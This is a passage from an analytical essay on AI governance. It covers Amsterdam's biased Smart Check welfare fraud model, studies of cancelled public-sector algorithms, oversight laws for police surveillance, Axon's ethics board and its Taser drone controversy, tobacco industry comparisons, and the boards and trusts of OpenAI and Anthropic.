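| Among those with nothing to investigate, share it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among those it flagged, share with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against foreigners and the fourth a bias against Dutch people. If one group's applications need investigating more often than another's, no model that sometimes flags people wrongly can treat both groups equally on all four measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly.

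By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

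The team then changed the weight given to each past case and retrained the model. It gave less weight to cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had needed investigating, and more to cases in which they had not. It did the reverse for Western nationalities. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags. The team did not try to correct any other bias, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. Still, Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, took the result as permission to go on: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

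### The pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed a closer look. Its bias had also switched direction, so it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged people with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

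The model probably flagged too many cases because more than half of those in its training data needed investigating, so it learned to predict problems often. A threshold above 0.56 would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the new bias.

The city judged the pilot more favorably. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the tests for bias were inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two methods directly.

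Amsterdam was much more open than most governments. When journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023, it handed them over immediately. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back the totals. But the full investigation came out in 2025, long after the project had ended, so it cannot have caused the project to end. The public register is less helpful, because its entry marks Smart Check as out of use but, in a version last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model picks out applications better than staff do.

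### The case against building it

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam had an official way to object through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 recipients and people from groups that represent them. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. It also complained that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory and that democratic control was lacking.

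The city acted on the complaints it could meet without giving up the project. It removed age from the model, cut the number of variables and carried on. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved the project, because members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal.

The elected city council had even less say at this stage. Its members heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt they were "being informed" when they should have had a debate about values, including when it is right to profile people at all.

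Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally on its AI systems. He accepted that the city had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend, but thought Smart Check was "fundamentally a bad idea".

His first argument was that nobody could correct all the bias. A model that treats migrants fairly on average may still be unfair to migrant women, and if the city fixes that, the model may still be unfair to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each group is smaller than the last, so the bias gets harder to detect. The pilot partly supported his argument, but it applies to caseworkers too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that ending it was itself a decision to go back to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

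De Zwart also argued that the city should not use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do in future, which nobody can really predict. This does not quite fit Smart Check, which estimated whether an application that had already been submitted contained a serious error. A better argument would be that people should be investigated only if something in their own application is suspicious, not because they resemble people who made mistakes in the past. But a caseworker's hunch often rests on such a resemblance too.

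The officials' best argument is that the city has to choose whom to investigate unless it investigates everyone or no one. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home. The city can measure a model's bias and try to reduce it, which it had never done systematically for its caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the rising cost of living, the endless paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants.

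De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would rescue the project by changing its purpose, and the same team might have been able to do it. It would raise some of the same privacy worries, but someone flagged by mistake would usually get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

### Why the city stopped

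In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, ended the project. The official reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

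So the stated reason for stopping was the system's performance. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would probably have continued, as it had after the earlier correction. But the people who objected to the system's purpose still had some influence. De Zwart had formally recommended stopping only weeks before, partly because he questioned using AI on such vulnerable people. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes growing political pressure, and Groot Wassink said some parties "would have rightly criticized me" for continuing with a biased algorithm.

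The alderman's condition was also extremely strict. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, and that you can only really establish it after it has happened. If so, a demand for certainty works much like a ban, even if it seems that a good enough system could meet it. The caseworkers who took the work back could not have met it either. The city has promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times.

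Bodaar now says that the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again: "Niente, zero, nada." The Participation Council had asked for nearly the same thing 20 months earlier, for a different reason.

Soon afterwards, on 24 January 2024, the city council abolished the advisory council. The published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) says an evaluation had found that the advisory system was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check, and there is no good evidence that the abolition was connected to it. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a replacement with six to twelve members. The city executive appoints them and must consider their advice if it arrives on time, but doesn't have to follow it. Members of the old council may not join, officially so that other people get a turn. In October 2025,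 Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) opened the new council to people with relevant expertise who are not recipients, while aiming to keep at least six places for recipients and their representatives.

These may be sensible administrative rules, but the executive chooses who will advise on its next project, and van der Vliet cannot be one of those advisers.

### What benefit recipients think

The Participation Council spoke for welfare recipients in one city. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) used three studies with 3,249 participants to test whether recipients elsewhere are also warier of AI than other people.

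In the first, 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom were receiving benefits, imagined that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide on a benefit application. An AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more people. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, participants marked their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections to get a decision a week earlier. Benefit recipients' answers were 5.9 points less favourable to AI than other people's.

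The second study involved 1,462 people in Britain, nearly half of them on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes. The gap was almost the same, at 5.7 points. Even when the AI was just as fast and accurate as a public servant, participants slightly preferred the human, with an average score of 45.4.

The researchers told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a human if they disliked the AI's decision. These participants believed it, but their preferences barely changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Max Planck Society's public summary, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says that the right of appeal slightly increased trust, which is more than the data support. It is not surprising that the right of appeal did little to reassure people, because an appeal helps after a wrongful rejection, when a claimant may already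 have gone weeks without money.

Some participants guessed how the other group would answer. People who were not on benefits overestimated recipients' willingness to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, where they earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and recipients gave speed about half as much weight as other people did. A government that promotes such a system to claimants by promising faster decisions may therefore overestimate how much they value speed.

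These gaps are modest on a 100-point scale. The questions were hypothetical and concerned awarding benefits, so we cannot infer from them how many recipients would reject a fraud-detection system. But the results are a good reason to ask recipients directly, because a poll of the whole public would mostly record the views of people the system will never be used to assess.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

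Smart Check is a single, unusually well-documented case. For a wider view, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and official documents. The search dates from 2020, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. They found 61 cases, including 32 in policing and law and 12 concerning benefit fraud, and examined 12 of the 61 in depth.

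Most cancellations had several causes, so the numbers add up to more than 61:

| Factor in the decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
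| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The figure for legal action overstates the role of the courts, because nine of the 19 cases involved city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, usually passed after years of campaigning. The other ten were mostly lawsuits and formal complaints. In one, a Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting benefit fraud, violated human rights.

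Official reviewers had some clear successes. Clearview AI stopped offering its service in Canada in response to an investigation by privacy commissioners. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outsiders to evaluate PRECOBS, its predictive policing software, and dropped it partly because of their findings.

Officials most often cancelled systems because they doubted the systems worked. These cancellations don't address objections to a system's purpose, because a version that worked would have survived. The bans come closer to a judgement about purpose, but Redden and colleagues report that 13 American cities banned facial recognition over bias and inaccuracy, and a supplier could try to fix both and offer the technology again.

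Help also tended to come late. Governments had put 31 of the 61 cancelled systems into use, and they cancelled 18 of those 31 after an official review or a legal challenge. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud falsely accused about 40,000 people. That system and Australia's Robodebt scheme both ran for years after critics had shown their damage.

We can't tell from this study how often oversight succeeds. Campaigners criticised 26 of the cancelled systems, but they may have criticised hundreds of others that are still running. To know whether criticism makes cancellation more likely, we would need to compare similar systems that did and did not face it. The search method also favours cases that made the news, so it probably missed many projects that officials dropped quietly because of cost or technical trouble.

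The database of AI controversies that Chappidi and Singh later searched at least includes systems that were not abandoned. Only about 4% of its entries involve abandoned systems, which suggests that public controversy seldom ends a system. But the database covers companies as well as governments, and in many of the controversies the critics may have wanted the system fixed and got their fix.

### Voting on police surveillance

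In most of these cases, critics had to stop systems that were already running. A campaign that began in the United States in 2016 aims to have the decision made before a system is in use. More than 20 cities and counties have since adopted laws known as CCOPS, for Community Control Over Police Surveillance. All 14 of the early laws Lawfare examined require police to report every year on how they use surveillance technology, and all but one let the local council or another body approve or reject new purchases.

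The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports such laws, wants them to be stricter. It argues in its guidance that a council should approve a technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs, and should review each approval every year. It would also require police to seek approval for equipment they already own and stop using it if the council refuses. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *New CCOPS on the Beat* found early signs that the laws were giving the public more information and local governments more control.

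A council with these powers can reject a technology because it objects to the purpose, which the Participation Council could not do. It is unclear how often councils do so. Even a reliable count of refusals would be hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that councils approve whatever police request or that police no longer request technologies they expect councils to reject.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles community group that wants to abolish police surveillance, opposes these laws. In *An Appeal to Advocates* (2016), published a month after Santa Clara County in California passed one, the group accepted that the law's supporters meant well but warned them not to "legitimize the surveillance state". It argued that a review process assumes the state may watch people as long as it follows the rules, and that approval makes the surveillance look like the community's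 choice. The group also distrusts the laws' origins, saying in Vice's *Police Surveillance Can’t Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished* that the American Civil Liberties Union's Los Angeles office worked with the city's police on a prototype in 2015.

The coalition prefers to organise residents against the programmes themselves. One of its targets was Operation LASER, which gave people risk scores for future crime and sent police after those with high scores. LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* recounts that LASER's creators compared the programme to a surgeon removing tumours. The police had ended LASER and another predictive programme, PredPol, by 2020, and the coalition credits its own campaigning for this.

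Campaigning probably mattered, but official oversight was also involved. Redden and colleagues cite the police inspector general's review of the Los Angeles programmes as an example of an oversight body making a significant difference. City councils, which the coalition does not trust to review surveillance, also passed the bans on facial recognition and predictive policing. The coalition's warning is strongest where a council has never refused anything and has no real intention of doing so. There, a vote gives the police a mandate, and residents who object have to campaign against the council's decision as well as the technology.

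## Do partial reforms reduce harm, or do they help a bad venture survive?

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition would not help improve a system it wanted to abolish. Critics of AI companies face the same choice. Someone who wants to ban the phone-monitoring app, for example, has to decide whether to lobby for the one-week deletion rule in the meantime.

### Why reform something you want to abolish?

Doctors and charities faced a similar problem with heroin. Needle exchanges give clean syringes to people who inject drugs. They keep injecting, but HIV spreads less. Supporters call this harm reduction.

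The argument also applies to any AI venture that critics can't stop for now. If a ban on the phone-monitoring app is at least three years away, the deletion rule protects people until then. A campaigner who refuses to ask for the rule gives up that protection on their behalf, and they might object.

Critics may also be wrong about a venture's purpose. Someone who is 70% sure that police should not use facial recognition has good reason to campaign against it. But he may be mistaken, and he may well lose the campaign. In either case, he should want the police to have evidence besides a facial recognition match before they arrest anyone.

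Review can even help end a system. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after its own tests revealed a bias that the city could not be sure of removing. Without those tests, it would have been easier for the city to continue.

The comparison with needle exchanges is imperfect, though, because an ethics board may greatly improve the reputation of the company that pays for it, while a charity that hands out syringes does nothing for the drug dealer's reputation.

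### How reform can help the venture

Ethics washing means using ethical procedures to look responsible or avoid regulation, without changing conduct. For example, a panel of well-known professors can reassure customers, recruits and politicians who would otherwise have avoided the company. It also takes up the time of people who might have campaigned against the company, and a legislature that was about to act may wait to see how the panel performs.

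The philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase in 2019 about an expert group he belonged to. The European Commission had appointed its 52 members to write ethics guidelines for AI, and by his count only four were ethicists. He helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. After other members objected, he said, the group deleted some of these and softened the rest into "critical concerns".

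If his account is right, the process turned an objection to certain purposes into a request for caution. But the European Union still banned some kinds of social scoring in its AI Act of 2024. The guidelines may have delayed that ban, though we can't know how fast the EU would have moved without them.

### Reforms that entrench and reforms that weaken

In the 1960s the philosopher André Gorz distinguished reforms that suit an existing system from "non-reformist reforms", which shift power away from it. Campaigners for the abolition of prisons and police have since turned this distinction into practical questions, such as whether a reform expands or shrinks the police's budget, tools and role.

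Police body cameras do badly on this test. Many communities wanted them so the public could see how officers behaved, and in 2023 the Canadian province of Alberta required them for all its police forces to increase transparency. Two years later, police in Edmonton, the provincial capital, were using body cameras to look for people on a watch list, according to Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The reform had put a camera on every officer, which made adding face recognition a much smaller step.

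An order to delete AI models can take away the product a flawed venture depends on. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, the owner of a photo storage app. The Commission had accused it of misleading customers about its use of face recognition, which it had developed partly with their pictures. Everalbum could stay in business, but it had to delete the models it had built from those pictures. A similar order against Clearview AI would leave it with very little to sell.

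Some reforms do both. Making face recognition equally accurate for every group, the remedy Powles thought perverse, would prevent some wrongful arrests, but it would also remove a popular argument against using the technology at all. It can take years to see which effect is larger.

### Axon and face recognition

Axon, the American maker of the Taser, is also the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. In April 2018 it set up an ethics board to advise on new AI products, though not to approve them. That month, civil rights groups told the board that some products were "categorically unethical to deploy", first among them live face recognition on body cameras, in a letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018). The groups also warned in the letter that the process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred people from the most heavily policed communities,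 as MPR News' *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018) reports.

Axon had invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join the board, but most declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. The eleven people serving a year later included lawyers, technologists and former police chiefs. Axon offered each of them $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings.

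The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (June 2019) advised Axon not to develop face matching, which compares a face with those in a database. The technology made too many mistakes on a moving camera in poor light, and it did worse with women, young people and people of colour. The board deliberately considered uses that seemed fairly uncontroversial, such as identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, and found problems even there. It thought of requiring the driver's consent, but people often don't feel free to refuse a police officer.

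The board said that no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open democratic process. But it left open whether the technology could ever be justified on body cameras, and it urged Axon to invest in making the algorithms work equally well for everyone.

Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, accepted the main advice. He promised not to sell face matching on the company's body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

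It is hard to say how much the board changed. Axon had told members that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so the promise required little change at first. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* pointed out that California was already considering a ban on face recognition in police body cameras. Axon's rival Motorola was also holding back from adding it. But police forces wanted the feature, and Axon, the market leader, went more than six years without putting it on an officer's camera, so the board probably deserves some of the credit. The promise also did not delay legislation in California, which passed a three-year ban a few months later.

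The civil rights groups had objected to the purpose of live face recognition. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* similarly objects that people in public places don't expect anyone to turn their faces into biometric maps without their consent. The board's advice, however, rested mainly on the technology's poor performance, so it would lose much of its force once the software improved.

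In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition in Edmonton. About 50 officers wore cameras that checked faces against two lists. One had 6,341 people whom the police had flagged, for instance as violent or armed, and the other had 724 people with serious criminal warrants. Officers on the street did not learn of matches, and colleagues reviewed them later at the station.

Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, explained that the technology had become much more accurate and the rules for overseeing it had become clearer. He also used the 2019 decision to argue that Axon was the right company for the job, because it had "both a reputation and practice of pausing when appropriate". Critics of ethics boards could cite this as a strong example of past restraint lending respectability to a later product.

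Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, wanted Axon to publish its evidence and complained that local legislators had not debated the trial. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had needed her approval, which the police disputed. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) reports that Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, thought the trial was likely the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had observed in Canada. A fault also stopped the matching for a week, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In April 2026 Edmonton's police commission was still expecting a report on the results.

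The board may have kept face recognition off Axon's cameras for several years, which is a real benefit even to someone who wanted a permanent ban. But it did not settle whether the cameras should ever have face recognition, and by 2025 the board no longer existed.

### The Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones so that police could stop a dangerous person from a distance instead of shooting them. The board considered it for more than a year, and The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* describes the arguments. Members with police experience recalled shootings in which such a weapon might have saved a life. Others feared that officers would use force more readily if they saw their targets only on a screen. Some police had already used ordinary Tasers on schoolchildren and on people in handcuffs, and the United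 States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality.

In spring 2022 the members voted 8–4 against even a small pilot. They knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also drew up safeguards. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University that staffed the board, lists several. The drone must never fire autonomously, officers must first try to de-escalate, and police must get legislative authorisation before using it. Members who opposed the pilot thus also tried to make it safer, as the harm-reduction argument recommends.

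A few weeks later gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 21 at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, where surveillance cameras would help them find an attacker. The board had never studied this idea. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith argued that the drones could save lives and belonged in the public debate about school safety.

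Nine of the twelve members resigned. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that the drones had no realistic chance of solving mass shootings and that the cameras would harm already overpoliced communities. One of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the earlier pilot. According to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith regretted that they had left before Axon could address their technical questions. But he paused the programme, and he said in a statement published by Police Magazine that the school drone was "an idea, not a product".

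The resignations seem to have achieved what the vote could not, although EFF (2022) also credited the many online protesters. But the resignations also had a downside. In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council under one of its own executive vice presidents. A year later, The Markup found that the new council had posted no public reports on Axon's website and that the old board's reports were no longer there. Smith wrote in 2025 that the council's insights had informed the Edmonton trial, but outsiders can't tell what it advised.

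Axon remained interested in armed drones. In 2023 it said again that it hoped to put "less-lethal" weapons on robots, and it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker with a device that disorients people with noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. By then it had not shipped any Taser drones. Its interest in drones has since grown. In November 2026 it agreed to become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, a deal worth $1.2 billion, according to Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S* (2026). The deal does not mean Axon will arm these drones.

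The Texas Tribune reports that another company, Campus Guardian Angel, was installing drones in three Florida schools in early 2026 to respond to active shooters. An ethics board can at best restrain the company that appoints it. Ryan Calo, one of the members who resigned, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop".

Would a more powerful board have done better? Smith had argued that if the board could govern Axon, the company would have to appoint more members who shared its view of public safety, which would defeat the point of outside advice. He may be right about his own company, but some frontier AI companies have given boards or trusts legal powers to avoid having to choose between independence and power.

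### Google's nine days

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight outside members were due to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met.

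Google's ethics panel never met, so we can't learn from it what such advice achieves. But it brought Google nine days of bad publicity, which is evidence against the idea that ethics panels reliably make companies look good.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, and no law prevented it from doing so.

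### The tobacco comparison

The cigarette industry is the best-documented case of an industry defending a harmful product with good works, because American lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer mounted, the companies founded a research committee with a board of independent scientists. The committee funded much genuine research, but for decades the companies also used it to suggest that scientists still didn't know whether smoking caused cancer.

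Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes to smokers who worried about their health. Machines measured less tar, but people drew harder on these cigarettes or smoked more of them, and their risk of disease hardly fell. The reform entrenched the product, because some smokers who might have quit switched to light brands instead.

Philip Morris also paid for television advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking. Melanie Wakefield and her colleagues reported in 2006 that older teenagers who were more exposed to these advertisements approved more of smoking and were more likely to intend to smoke. The study gives no sign that the advertisements worked, though this correlation does not prove that they backfired.

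The World Health Organization (WHO) called social responsibility in the tobacco industry "an inherent contradiction" in the title of a 2003 report. A responsible company tries to reduce the harm it does, but a cigarette company makes money only if people smoke, and smoking kills up to half of those who don't quit. Under the guidelines to the WHO's tobacco treaty, governments should not endorse the industry's programmes or take part in them.

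Guido Palazzo and Ulf Richter (2005) largely accept that charity and self-regulation do not work in the tobacco industry, but they think a cigarette company can still owe people honesty and decent conduct along its supply chain. That seems right, because a company that should not sell cigarettes should still not use child labour to grow the tobacco. Margaret Lindorff and her colleagues (2012) go further and argue that companies in controversial industries can create real social value by minimising harm.

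Ye Cai, Hoje Jo and Carrie Pan (2012) found that American companies in controversial industries were worth more to investors when they did more on social responsibility. Cai, Jo and Pan took this as evidence against the view that social responsibility programmes are window-dressing. But we would also expect a higher share price if the programmes made harmful companies look respectable.

Partial reform can reduce harm even when it leaves an industry's purpose unchanged. Taxes, limits on advertising and smoke-free laws helped cut smoking among American adults from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022, without a ban on cigarettes. Governments imposed these measures and they reduced sales, whereas the tobacco companies' own programmes allowed them to sell as many cigarettes as before.

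The comparison between tobacco and AI is weak in two ways. Cigarettes are one kind of product, and there is no longer serious dispute that they kill. "AI" covers undressing apps, welfare software and tools for designing medicines, and people reasonably disagree about many of them. The WHO's argument fits an undressing app well but fits Axon much less well, because Axon's stun guns may replace firearms.

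Regulators also depend on AI companies in a way they never depended on cigarette makers. Epidemiologists could compare smokers with non-smokers without Philip Morris's permission, but someone who wants to study a dangerous model before its release needs the company to give her access, and a rule against all cooperation would prevent that. AI ventures can be worse than cigarette makers in one respect, because they can harm people who are not their customers, such as those in Clearview's database, while cigarettes mostly harm the people who buy them.

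### When does staying on become complicity?

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and push the research along faster. Someone who looks only at the consequences will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored the important fact that George himself would be doing work he believes is wrong.

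In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on factors including how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it and what she knows. They also think that someone can be complicit and still be right to stay. Aid workers faced this in 1994 in refugee camps controlled by perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. Their food kept innocent people alive but also strengthened the killers, and some organisations left while others remained. An adviser or safety researcher at an objectionable AI company is in a similar position.

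On this view, an engineer who builds an armed drone bears more responsibility than a professor who advises the company against it twice a year. But advice can be a large contribution if the company needs the professor's name to win a contract. An expert who helped the mulching company balance its selections would be deeply complicit, because her work made the scheme easier to defend without saving anyone.

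The main question for an adviser is whether her advice protects people more than her name helps the venture. The clearest sign of influence is that the company gives up something it wanted and could have sold. Former members of Axon's ethics board say the company withdrew a tool for collecting social media data and held back on face recognition. Rewritten principles or added training alone are much weaker evidence of influence.

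Outsiders may struggle to check such claims. Axon's board had agreed to keep its discussions of a product confidential if the company never brought it to market, so the public may not know about some of the board's greatest successes. An adviser with no influence could also hint at secret victories. Companies could help by letting advisers publish each year how many proposals they opposed and what happened to each, without commercial details.

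The timing of a board's reviews and its independence are also evidence of whether it can reduce harm. Axon's board found that it could change a product far more easily before the company had spent money on the design. Its members could speak to the press without permission about products that were already public, and they helped choose new members. A panel that sees only finished products, and whose members the company can remove at will, will find it hard to change anything.

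Deciding in advance what would justify leaving is also sensible, because each small compromise can make the next seem reasonable. The members of Axon's ethics board had a fairly clear reason to leave, since the company had promised to consult them and then did not. Outsiders had often attacked them for working with Axon at all. Friedman told The Record that after the resignations, several people from civil liberties and racial justice groups wrote to say he had been right both to do the work and to stop when he did.

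## Can the boards and trusts of frontier AI companies overrule the business?

Axon's ethics board could advise the company, and its members could resign when that failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by giving legal powers to people who are supposed to put humanity ahead of investors. These people can formally overrule the business, but it is less clear that they can in practice, because the best-known attempt failed within five days.

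### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its directors soon realised that donations would not pay for what they wanted to build, so in 2019 they moved the work into a for-profit company that the non-profit controlled. Investors could earn only a limited multiple of what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The non-profit's directors chose their own successors and apparently had a duty only to the mission.

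On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter (2026) describe the episode in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, learned of the dismissal only moments beforehand, and within days it offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the board resigned. When an executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman, and all but one of the directors agreed to leave.

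OpenAI's board had the legal power it needed, but it could not make 700 people stay. They could have left and done much the same work at Microsoft, where the board would have had no say.

Accounts differ on whether the directors were trying to protect the public. Fried and Reiter think that worries about safety were at least part of the reason, while Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead. The episode is discouraging either way, because a board that cannot remove a chief executive it distrusts would probably also struggle to remove one it considers dangerous.

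### OpenAI since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the non-profit with a large shareholding but no control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, had to approve any such change. After talking to them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge, and the two officials accepted the revised plan that October.

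OpenAI's for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Investors' profits are no longer capped. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company after the change, but it appoints every director and can dismiss any of them. The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year with two-thirds of their votes, but the Foundation picks the replacements.

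The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors "must solely consider the Mission" and ignore profit. The attorneys general insisted on these terms and can intervene if OpenAI breaks them. OpenAI therefore cannot abolish the committee on its own, which makes the committee partly an external check.

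Most of the time, though, Altman decides, as chief executive, whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal group first assesses the model's risks, and he can designate someone else to make the final decision. The committee would have to step in to reverse it. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two directors without a seat on the company's board are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

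Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024 to enforce its mission. He claimed that Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, had broken the founding agreement. A California jury found in May 2026 that he had waited too long to sue, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?*, Tallarita (2024) saw the first version of Musk's suit as a sign of how hard it is for even well-intentioned founders to commit a company to an enforceable purpose. The attorneys general can still act, but Fried and Reiter suspect that these officials lack the will, the means or the political influence to do so effectively.

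### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its main addition to that structure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023. The Trust holds one special share that has no financial rights but lets it elect four of the company's seven directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust is designed to keep its five trustees free of financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

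In October 2026 the Trust had one vacancy and four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

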